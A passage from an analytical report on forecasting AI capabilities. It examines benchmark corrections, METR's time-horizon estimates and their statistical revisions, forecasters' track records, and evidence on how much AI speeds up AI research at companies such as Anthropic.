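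The forecast and the outcome are mismatched because the test changed in between. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems; Epoch AI had originally estimated 7%. According to Stewart, the corrections raised all the AI models' scores but left their ranking much the same.

A deliberately harsh correction shows how little this helps the forecast. Suppose that no AI model could have earned a point on any of the faulty problems. The highest possible score on the old version would then have been 58%, and an AI model that solves 94% of sound problems would have scored

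0.94 × 58% ≈ 55%

Subtracting another 15 points, the full o3 gap, leaves about 40%, which is still above the forecast with three months to go. The 40% recorded at the end of 2025, before the corrections existed, had also exceeded the forecast a year early.

When a forecast is closer to the result, the same correction can change whether it was too high or too low. In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that FrontierMath scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set of problems in the new version, which corresponds to about 50% on the old version if the faulty problems were all impossible. The projection was therefore too low by the new version and might have been too high by the old one.

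Todd attributes the miss mainly to expecting a rate between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, when the faster trend continued. Todd also treated equal percentage-point gains as equal progress, although on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Three of the five panel forecasts that Todd graded fell inside the stated intervals. The other miss was also too low. The panel predicted a score of 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, but 53% was recorded a year before that date.

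Todd's wider review found that superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This pattern did not hold for every benchmark, as forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

### The same tasks on two platforms

METR tested whether every change of software moves scores by tens of points, as ARC-AGI-3 might suggest. It was replacing Vivaria, the platform it had built for running its tests, with Inspect, a widely used one from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran five AI models on the same tasks on both platforms and computed their 50% time horizons.

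| AI model | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

METR then ran a paired test, comparing each AI model's scores task by task to remove the effect of task difficulty. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed statistically significant differences, and both did better on Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that Vivaria's prompts and agent software improved those two models' performance slightly.

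Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed twice as much as o3's, but its task scores did not differ significantly. This is probably because a horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks near the limit of an AI model's ability, while the paired test uses all the tasks. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on Inspect ran from 71 to 437 minutes, so the shift from 122 to 164 minutes is small relative to the uncertainty.

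Some of the five horizons also rose while others fell, and their average on a logarithmic scale fell by only about 6%. When METR repeated the comparison on its newer set of tasks with three AI models, the results were nearly the same on both platforms. For example, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. This change of platform therefore acted mostly like random error for a trend fitted through many AI models. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score at every level of effort, as a shared error would.

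METR's result is encouraging for its own series, but it compares two set-ups that both worked reasonably well, so it is a poor guide to cases where one set-up lacks something the AI model relies on.

### The best achievable score or a standardised one

Forecasters disagree about which kind of score to predict. The AI Futures Project graded its SWE-bench Verified prediction against the best actual score. That makes sense for a scenario about what AI will do to the world, because companies and attackers will use whichever tools work best. OpenAI similarly argues that tests should use the settings of its products, since those match real use. The best score matters even more when forecasting danger, because a weak setup would make a dangerous model look safe.

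A best score depends on how much testing people have done. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. If repeated runs of an AI model have a standard deviation of three points, the best of six will on average be about four points above the typical run, and the best of twenty nearly six. A record score can therefore rise partly because people run more tests. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves.

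This suspicion can go too far, as most of the GPQA scores that developers reported agreed closely with Epoch AI's independent runs. But GPQA is a set of simple questions on which prompts make little difference, so the agreement is weaker evidence about benchmarks that depend on agent software.

Extrapolating a series of scores or comparing developers requires fixed conditions, which a standardised set-up provides. But it disadvantages AI models that depend more on what it leaves out. In *Results*, GPT-6.2 is ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72%. On the standard set-up, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Even a forecast of which of the two would score higher therefore can't be resolved until someone specifies the set-up.

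Pimpale and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, one for the best available tools and one for a simple standard set-up. When a forecast doesn't specify a set-up, the fairest default is the one used for the data the forecaster extrapolated, with the other result reported next to it. If those data are standard scores, the argument for using the best score has no bearing on whether the extrapolation worked.

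Forecasts of the best achievable score also need a cut-off date for the evidence. Suppose someone predicted that an AI model available by the end of August 2026 would be capable of scoring 95% on ARC-AGI-3. On 31 August the highest score in *Results* was Opus 5's 30.16%, so the prediction looked badly wrong. But if the later score of 99.95% holds for comparable games, the prediction was correct.

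## METR's time horizon: an outcome that is re-estimated

Unlike a recorded benchmark score, a METR time horizon can change years after the test. METR calculates each horizon by fitting a curve to about a thousand test runs, and when it changes the tasks, the human working times or the fitting, the horizons of old AI models change too. It revised its tasks and some of the times in January 2026, corrected a mistake in the fitting in March and published an update with much longer tasks in November. Anyone grading an older forecast has to decide which version of the series to use for the starting point and for the outcome.

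*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and reported that the horizon of the leading AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024.

### From working times to a horizon

METR starts by timing people on its tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes the series, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI models and work as fast as they can. The recorded time for a task is the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times from successful attempts only. METR thinks these times are probably longer than an expert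 would need in a normal job, because its contractors start each task with no background on it.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians, reports that tasks typically get about four human attempts, but that METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate for those tasks.

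Each AI model then tries each task six to eight times, and a program marks every run as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which runs from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task. METR chooses h and β separately for each AI model to make the curve match the model's results as closely as possible. The probability of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. Each task from a large family of similar tasks counts for less in the fit.

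METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which together imply a β of about 0.6. The curve then gives a success rate of 98% on one-minute tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Doubling task length near the 50% horizon lowers the success rate by only ten percentage points, so a ten-point error in the AI model's success rate on long tasks moves the estimated horizon by about a factor of two. METR's suite in early 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so ten points is about three tasks.

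METR calculates a confidence interval with a *bootstrap*. It draws task families at random from its list, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It refits the curve to this resampled dataset, repeats the procedure many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. Alexander Barry, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. But the procedure treats the human times as exact and the shape of the curve as correct.

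More attempts at the same tasks would not narrow the interval much, because an eighth run on a task mostly repeats the results of the first seven. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, as the basic fit assumes, an AI model's runs on a task would all have the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual share is 83%. METR at the time put GPT-5's horizon in the middle of the range from 90 minutes to three hours of human working time, but on tasks in that range GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

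The intervals of different AI models are also not independent. All the models faced the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every horizon. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains that this makes the ratio between two horizons more certain than either horizon alone.

### January 2026: the old values move

METR's first suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026 it added 73, removed 15 and changed 53 others, giving 228. It revised the human time for 26 of the changed tasks. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 AI models in the series. The table shows six of them in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

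| AI model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

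All the new values lie inside the old intervals except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. This is less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new, because the bootstrap allows for a completely fresh set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the 170 old ones, though it altered some. METR attributes most of the changes in the values to the tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the new testing software.

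METR's new estimates were lower for old AI models and higher for new ones, which made the trend steeper even though the models themselves had not changed. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. For those released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR suspects that the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore follow a slightly different trend.

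The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but only because METR had to combine two versions of the data. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and used their old horizons in both trends. If the new tasks would have lowered those horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, the combined series starts too high and dips at GPT-4, which would make growth after 2023 look faster than it was. METR noticed that the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

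The revision can change a judgement about the pace of progress. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time for that year was about 135 days, compared with 210 historically, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but not much faster. The old horizons for just Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out five and a half months apart, give a doubling time of 126 days, close to his estimate. The new horizons give 89 days, more than twice the historical pace. Two AI models are too few to establish a trend, but someone writing the same post with the January data could easily have reached a different conclusion.

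Other readers treated the revision itself as new information about AI progress. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post on the update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and contrasts the update with METR's earlier seven-month doubling time. But the two estimates use different tasks and cover different periods. The seven-month estimate covered 2019 onwards, and the old task suite already gave tenfold growth a year for AI models released since 2024.

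### A penalty that made the curves too flat

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Its software had been choosing h and β to maximise ten times the goodness of fit, minus the square of β. Subtracting a penalty like this is called regularisation, and statisticians often use it to keep a curve from following chance patterns too closely. This penalty favoured small values of β, which made every curve flatter than the data warranted.

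A curve that is too flat overestimates the horizon of a strong AI model and underestimates that of a weak one. Most tasks in the suite are much shorter than the horizon of Opus 4.6, so its results fix the curve at high success rates. If the curve falls too gently from there, it reaches 50% at too long a task length. Most of the tasks are too long for a weak AI model, and a gentle slope then puts the 50% point at too short a task length. According to Barry, the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

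The mistake therefore exaggerated growth, but only slightly over several years. In the corrected data, the horizon doubled every 138 days from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. If the correction alone lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 20%, the doubling time before the correction would have been 132 days.

Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. The logistic formula makes failure on a one-minute task extremely unlikely for a strong AI model, so a few such failures make the whole curve less steep. Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. Barry also tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve. Most gave recent AI models shorter 50% horizons, and the results for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about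 1.5. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI models performed best on data left out of the fit.

A few tasks can affect the estimated horizon as much as the formula does. METR has published about 15% of its tasks. Excluding them lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other AI models change by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from four machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts and Opus 4.5 in at most half. That pattern would normally suggest contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, Barry found no sign of memorised answers, and Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems generally.

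### Noise in the human times

Barry is least sure about the human times. Barry compared several people's times on the same task and estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. Averaging four successful attempts narrows that factor to about 1.6. For an expert's estimate, the factor is about four. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, so the least reliable times are mostly on the tasks that matter most for the newest AI models.

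Noise in the human times flattens the curve that relates success to task length, just as noise in compute figures flattens a line that predicts scores from compute. An AI model that solves a "20-hour" task may have solved one that takes a person ten hours, so the estimated horizons of the strongest AI models are too long.

Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but anyone can add more. Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

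1. Set the size of the noise. On a natural logarithmic scale Barry used a standard deviation of 1.05 for an expert's estimate and 0.78 for a single human attempt, divided by the square root of the number of attempts.
2. Multiply every task time by a random factor from that distribution, refit the curve and record the new horizon. Do this 200 times for each of several noise levels, where a level λ adds λ times the existing variance.
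3. Fit a smooth curve to the average horizon as λ rises, and follow it backwards to λ = −1, where the total noise would be zero.

For Opus 4.6, the result is 7 hours 38 minutes, a cut of 36%. The last step is the weak one because it extends a trend to where there can be no data. Even within the simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Barry could not rule out a true correction anywhere between 0 and 60%.

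In a cruder check that avoids the extrapolation, Barry capped every recorded time at eight hours, reasoning that several tasks probably do take at least that long. Recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some AI models still had horizons above eight hours, so wildly overestimated times for long tasks are not the main reason for the high values. SIMEX also brought the competing formulas closer together. Four of them had disagreed about Opus 4.6, but after the correction all four gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

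Noise had little effect on the estimates for AI models before Opus 4.5. This is the more awkward finding for forecasters, because an error that appears only at the end of a series changes the slope. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, a span of just under a year, the recorded horizon doubled every 97 days. With the SIMEX value for Opus 4.6, it doubled every 118 days. If the series starts from GPT-4 instead, the same correction only raises the doubling time from 138 days to 150.

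### From two minutes to thirty

METR assumes in its formula that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting one flexible curve of difficulty against human time for all the models. Difficulty rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling, as METR assumes, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 3-minute one.

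Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested both of their statistical fits on task families left out of the fitting, using scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. Both fits beat METR's approach on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which is possible because those intervals are calculated on the assumption that the straight line is correct. For the strongest AI models, the old and new fits nearly coincide.

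This affects the trend less than one might expect. Besides horizons, the new fit gives each AI model a general ability score, which does not depend on converting ability into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. The straight line was wrong in one place but close enough overall to rank the AI models and space them sensibly. METR's chart may thus show ability well but have unreliable labels between 2 and 30 minutes. Forecasts of the trend can still be sound despite that, but a claim that AI reached a "15-minute horizon" on some date in 2024 is much less certain.

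No one knows how difficulty changes for tasks longer than about a day. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there might be another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal either.

### The November 2026 update

By spring the suite had few hard tasks left. Opus 4.6 had at least one success on 14 of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

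On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) gives the main result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relying on a report by The Information. With much longer tasks in the suite, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days).

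The new headline figure, a week of human work, agrees with the old series. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and doubling every 110 days gives about 46 hours in mid-September, the month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Starting from Barry's noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes gives 29 hours. A week is closer to the first figure, but it is too rough to show which starting point was right. The older horizons may also have changed even though the newest one fits the trend. In January, individual values moved by as much as 57% while the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed. A backtest that spans November therefore needs old and new AI models measured on the same suite.

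### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted how long the leading 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a median prediction of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The longest horizon then on record was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Extrapolating from the long-run doubling time gave slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case growth had sped up.

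METR's January revision appeared shortly afterwards. The next table projects the horizon of Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 using each of METR's doubling times. This is cruder than fitting a trend, but it separates the effect of the revision from the effect of choosing a period.

| AI models used for the trend | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
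| Since 2024 | 62 hours | 124 hours |

Two of the three extrapolations fall within Cotra's range with the old data, but only one does with the new data. The estimated horizon of Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, so almost all of the change in the extrapolations comes from the growth rate. Cotra's range was reasonable given the data available on 14 January, but it would have been hard to defend a month later.

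By 5 March Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 already had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours with ten months left in the year, though the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could still be measured.

The Mythos Preview result shows that a single measurement could do little to check the January forecast. METR's 95% interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, which easily contains Cotra's whole range. The two ranges are not quite comparable, because Cotra's runs from the 20th to the 80th percentile and so covers only 60% of the probability. If METR's error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, its 60% interval for Mythos Preview is about 14 to 32 hours. METR's uncertainty in May about an AI model it had already tested was therefore nearly as large as Cotra's uncertainty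 in January about a model that did not yet exist.

The November figure makes the forecast look better than Cotra thought in March. If a week of work means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra was at the forecast's 80th percentile in September. Another three and a half months at the reported pace would take the leading horizon to nearly 80 hours, above the January range and below the March guess. But if that figure is off by a factor of two either way, it could be anywhere from 40 to 160 hours, which reaches both the January range and the March guess.

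Even if METR measured each horizon precisely, the longest one on record might not belong to the strongest AI model, because METR does not test every model. In August 2026 it still listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Cotra also doubts that the measure remains meaningful for projects that take people weeks, because people can divide such projects among a team. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead, but a forecast in hours of one person's work could not be graded against that measure.

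### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The levels in METR's series are much less certain than the growth rate. As with compute estimates, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor c leaves the doubling time unchanged. It only shifts when the trend reaches a given level, by log₂(c) doubling times.

ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of 29 November, by treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact and carrying that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. At a doubling time of 110 days, that would bring forward or delay any milestone by about four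 and a half months. Random uncertainty in the times mattered less, widening the intervals by 14%.

ErnestScribbler also accounted for people who tried a task and failed. METR leaves them out, so its task times come only from people who succeeded. Including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, which roughly offsets Barry's correction for noise. Applying both corrections to Opus 4.6 lowers its horizon from 12 hours to between 10 and 11. Noise hardly affects the horizons of older AI models, so for them only the upward correction matters.

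An error changes the doubling time if it grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to better people, which the public data cannot rule out. Their times would then be shorter than a typical expert's, and the gap would widen with task length. Suppose the people on one-minute tasks worked at a typical speed, those on ten-hour tasks worked twice as fast, and the advantage grew steadily in between. A task that takes a typical expert ten hours would be recorded as taking five, so the recorded times would span about eight doublings instead of nine. A recorded doubling time of 131 days would then correspond to a true one of about 117.

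Even a bias that grows gradually to twofold on the longest tasks changes the doubling time by only about a tenth. The effect is larger if the bias appears abruptly on those tasks, because it then affects only the newest AI models. METR could resolve much of this uncertainty by releasing data on who timed which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested. METR says its software contractors have more experience than those who worked on machine learning and cybersecurity, so the contractors' skill varied across fields.

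### Exponential growth or something faster

If the time horizon grows exponentially, its doubling time is constant. Some forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink, because AI will speed up AI research or because very long tasks may need few skills beyond those needed for shorter ones. The two views lead to very different dates for when AI will reach a given time horizon, so it would be useful to know which one the data supports.

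Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the data supports neither. Moss fitted four growth curves to the January data, estimating the difficulty of each task at the same time. The curves included a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is exponential growth, and a quadratic, which can bend upwards. All four were similar over the past data and predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

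For example, two curves can pass through the same two horizons, 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. One has a constant doubling time of 151 days. The other starts with a doubling time of about 200 days, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Date | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 34 minutes | 23 minutes |
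| September 2026 | 21 hours | 53 hours |
| End of 2026 | 34 hours | 157 hours |
| End of 2027 | 179 hours | 78,000 hours |

Halfway through the data, where the gap between the two curves is near its widest, they differ by a factor of less than 1.5. That is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single AI model, which is about a factor of two either way. Two years after the data end, one curve predicts a time horizon of about a month of human work and the other predicts nearly forty years. GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon of a week of work falls between the two curves' predictions for September, and a factor-of-two error in that estimate would cover both.

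METR prefers the exponential. In its original analysis, which covered AI models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. This is good evidence against extreme shapes but weaker evidence against a gentle bend, which can lie very close to an exponential over a few years.

Moss and the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler are compatible, because we can know the average slope of a line to within 10% without knowing whether it bends. A bend can come from errors that affect only the latest AI models, such as noise in the times of long tasks, but not from an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor.

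Noise could explain some of the recent acceleration, and possibly most of it. The recorded doubling time was 174 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 97 days from there to Opus 4.6. Barry's 36% correction raises the second figure to 118 days, which is still a clear acceleration. A 60% correction, which Barry could not exclude, raises it to 153 days and removes most of the acceleration. However, GPT-5 also lies well above the slower trend, and Barry found that noise had little effect on AI models that early. GPT-5's high position depends instead on the January revision, which raised its horizon by more than half.

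The November doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days) supports a faster pace than the seven months METR first reported, but it does not support continuing acceleration. The January estimate for AI models released since 2024 was 89 days, and if the doubling time had kept shrinking, the November estimate should have been lower. The comparison is loose because the two estimates used different tasks and probably covered different periods. A single change to faster exponential growth around 2024 fits both estimates at least as well as a doubling time that is still shrinking.

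## How much AI speeds up AI research

Whether AI progress stays exponential or accelerates depends largely on how much AI contributes to its own development. Forecasting models of fast progress contain a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. The loop is stronger when AI speeds up research more.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still used METR's time horizons to predict when AI could do all of a company's coding (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, it preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) subtracts 1 from the uplift, estimates how long the remainder takes to double, and extrapolates. Small errors matter a great deal while the uplift is low. If the true uplift is 1.2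 and the recorded value is 1.4, the forecast starts one doubling too far ahead.

A developer knows its own training compute, but nobody, even inside the company, knows the true research speed-up from AI. The speed-up is the company's actual progress relative to the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

### Faster coding, faster experiments, faster progress

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code), running them and analysing the results. Benchmarks mostly test the coding. If AI multiplies the speed of a share p of the work by s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

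total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Tripling the speed of 40% of the work speeds up the work as a whole by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 3), or 1.36. Even if AI did that 40% instantly, the overall speedup would be only 1.67-fold.

This formula covers the researchers' own work. Overall progress also depends on computing power, both for experiments and for training larger AI models, and faster researchers do not create more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally for finding better algorithms. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of the researchers' speed. If better algorithms and more training compute also normally contribute equally to progress, then

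overall speed-up = ½ + ½ × √(speed-up of researchers' work)

Doubling the researchers' speed raises overall progress by only 21%. The table runs the formula backwards.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take a four- to ninefold speed-up of labour, then raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner. "AI has doubled the speed of research" could therefore describe two companies whose researchers get very different amounts of help, depending on whether the speaker means the speed of labour or of overall progress.

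### METR's trials with open-source developers

Randomised trials give the cleanest evidence on coding speed, the narrowest of these quantities. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

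Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80). Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers', as economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

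The 19% slowdown includes a statistical adjustment. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance those tasks were slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts. They also warn against generalising, because the developers knew their large, complex projects unusually well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The result is weak evidence about research at an AI company or about later AI models.

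METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The returning developers' interval is equivalent to working at 0.92 to 1.61 times their speed without AI, a range that would include most forecasts it might be used to check.

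The selection of developers and tasks is a bigger problem than the wide intervals. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those surveyed, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Time was also hard to measure, because some developers who ran several AI agents at once could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

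A trial can greatly underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 80 of them and by 90% on the other 20. The true saving is 22%, but if the developer withholds those 20 tasks, the measured saving is 5%. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

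METR therefore calls its estimates unreliable and probably a lower bound for these developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, puts the overall speed-up at about 6%, or 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. Reweighting can correct for kinds of tasks that are too rare in the data, but not for tasks that nobody submitted.

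### Anthropic's counts of code and AI-led research

AI companies have data that no outside trial can match, but much of it measures something other than speed. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In its October share filing, Anthropic put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures count the same thing, code merged per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and useful work is unlikely to have grown that much.

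The code count is still some evidence of a speedup. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as fast. Under the formula above, doubling researchers' speed adds about a fifth to overall progress, so the eightfold increase could correspond to a gain of about that size.

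In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own AI models. The share doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research, because it leaves out the time people spend supervising, the help AI gives with the other 74%, and whether anyone would have done the AI-led work otherwise. If 26% of the old workload now took no human time and nothing else changed, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast.

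Some estimates come from asking staff directly how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% gain in productivity, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. The LessWrong user wunan cites an Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new AI model, in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. Cotra reports that by November 2026 staff were informally estimating a speed-up of about 12x.

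METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026 and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. It also noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

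METR then got much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

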